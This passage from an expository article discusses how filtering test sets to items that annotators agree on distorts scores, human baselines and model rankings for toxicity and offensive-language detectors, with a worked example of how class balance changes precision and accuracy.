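The oracle's recall of 0.49 means about half of all stable "toxic" opinions were about comments that most annotators considered non-toxic. Any system that follows the majority will miss those opinions. The real model's recall was no worse, so its low score mostly reflects the limits of giving everyone the same yes-or-no answer, and is weak evidence about whether the model understood the comments.

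These limits depend on the task. The oracle agreed with 99.7% of stable opinions about which sense of a word a sentence used, 91% about what a picture showed, and 63% about whether an article was credible. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering out contested items because users still hold the discarded opinions and a deployed model has to decide on such comments. Their objection is stronger when researchers present a test score as a forecast of how users will react than when they use it only to compare models on clear cases.

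### Comparisons with people

A test set of agreed items is especially misleading about human performance. The two experts who labeled the comments necessarily score 100% on the ones they agreed on, so their score can't serve as a human benchmark for models.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such selection matters when language models rate software documentation. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 short messages explained a change to a program. On the half of the messages with the most disagreement, GPT-4's alpha with the raters' median was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4 because a median is steadier than one person's rating. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer significant.

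On contested summaries of code, another model still led after this correction. The researchers then replaced the model with a human rater and selected the contested items by the other raters' disagreement. The human rater's "lead" was even larger. Selecting items on which certain people disagree makes those people look unreliable and makes anyone outside the group look good by comparison.

Selecting only unanimous items makes any model look worse beside the raters, because it guarantees that the raters agree perfectly. When He and colleagues used five raters to select unanimous messages and tested the sixth, the sixth rater's alpha with the others was 0.76 rather than 1. GPT-4 still did significantly worse, so part of the human lead was real. Newer models weren't consistently better. On code summaries that all raters scored identically for content, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5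 reached alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68. Agreed items can be difficult for models, although these results concern software rather than insults.

### Comparisons between models

Researchers often care more about which model is best than about a model's exact score. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether rankings depend on the choice of annotators. The dataset contained 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary online workers and two screened experts. Jha used the 2,885 pairs on which the two workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The workers' label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% the two groups chose opposite winners.

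The six chatbots still ranked in the same order under both sets of labels, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha warns that this was partly luck, since changing the annotators shifted each chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points and two chatbots were less than one point apart. He estimates a 28% chance that at least one of six chatbots would change places, rising to 86% with ten chatbots in the same range of scores. Large differences between models on a test set of agreed items are therefore fairly reliable, but small ones may depend on which annotators labelled the items.

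Adding contested items doesn't necessarily make comparisons fairer. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied adversarial filtering, which keeps difficult items and removes easy ones. The method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

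Filtering made the tests harder. On one inference task with three possible answers, most of the 18 models scored 80–90% at first, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used to filter the items. Agreement among annotators was also unusually low on the remaining items. Rankings changed with the choice of filtering model, and almost every model dropped several places when it was the one used for filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They argue that accuracy against a single label is inadequate for such items, and suggest collecting more judgements and scoring models against the distribution of labels.

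In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) asked models from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a post was political or concerned Saxony, so the researchers calculated F1 against majority labels for these questions. Annotators agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking. For those questions the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who said yes.

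The largest models did best or nearly best on the agreed questions. On intolerance, one of the three contested questions, the medium-sized model in each family came closest to the annotators, with Brier scores of 0.17 against 0.31 for the largest Gemma and 0.12 against 0.20 for the largest Qwen (lower is better). Ruiz and colleagues conclude that tests based on consensus can overstate what models can do. But the largest Qwen was the best of its family on the other two contested questions. The study also divided its data by question, not by post, and used different measures for agreed and contested questions. It therefore shows that the best model for one question may not be the best for another, but not that limiting a test to agreed posts inflates scores.

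### What a score on agreed items can support

A test set of agreed items can support claims about how well models handle cases that one group of annotators found clear. It can also support comparisons between models on those cases if the differences are large enough. It can't show how well a model recognises contested meaning, because it contains no contested comments. It also can't give the error rate on a platform, where some comments are contested and the class balance is different.

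Class balance alone can change scores a great deal. In the estimates for 400,000 tweets, 11% were offensive by majority vote, but only 5% of the unanimous tweets were. Competition organisers often add offensive tweets, and they made up 25% of the relabelled OffensEval sample. Suppose a detector always catches 60% of offensive tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On 10,000 tweets, it would score:

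| Offensive share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unanimous tweets) | 300 | 475 | 39% | 93% | 95% |
| 11% (all tweets) | 660 | 445 | 60% | 91% | 89% |
| 25% (offensive tweets added) | 1,500 | 375 | 80% | 86% | 75% |

Filtering for full agreement raises the detector's accuracy by two points but lowers its precision from 60% to 39%, because fewer offensive tweets remain. The detector also beats the majority-class baseline before filtering but falls below it afterward. Adding offensive tweets has the opposite effect, so a filtered test set can make the same detector look better or worse, depending on the measure and on how the researchers collected the data.

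If researchers publish the shares of offensive and harmless tweets that a detector flags, anyone can recalculate its precision for a different class balance. With R as the share of offensive tweets flagged, F as the share of harmless ones flagged, and s as the offensive share on the platform,

precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

This corrects only for class balance. A real platform also has contested tweets, which are harder to match to a label, so R would probably be lower and F higher there than on agreed tweets.

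The same evidence allows a rough estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on all 4,000 of Chen and Wang's pairs. GPT-4o labelled 77% of the agreed pairs correctly. The models' error rates were higher on contested comments than on unanimous ones, by 9 to 28 percentage points in the Arabic data and by 22 to 28 points on HateXplain. A similar gap would put GPT-4o's accuracy between 49% and 68% on the 903 dropped pairs, and between 71% and 75% on the full set. This is much narrower than the 60% to 82% that the counts alone allow, but it assumes that the gap for Chinese comments with four possible labels is similar to the gap for the Arabic and English ones.
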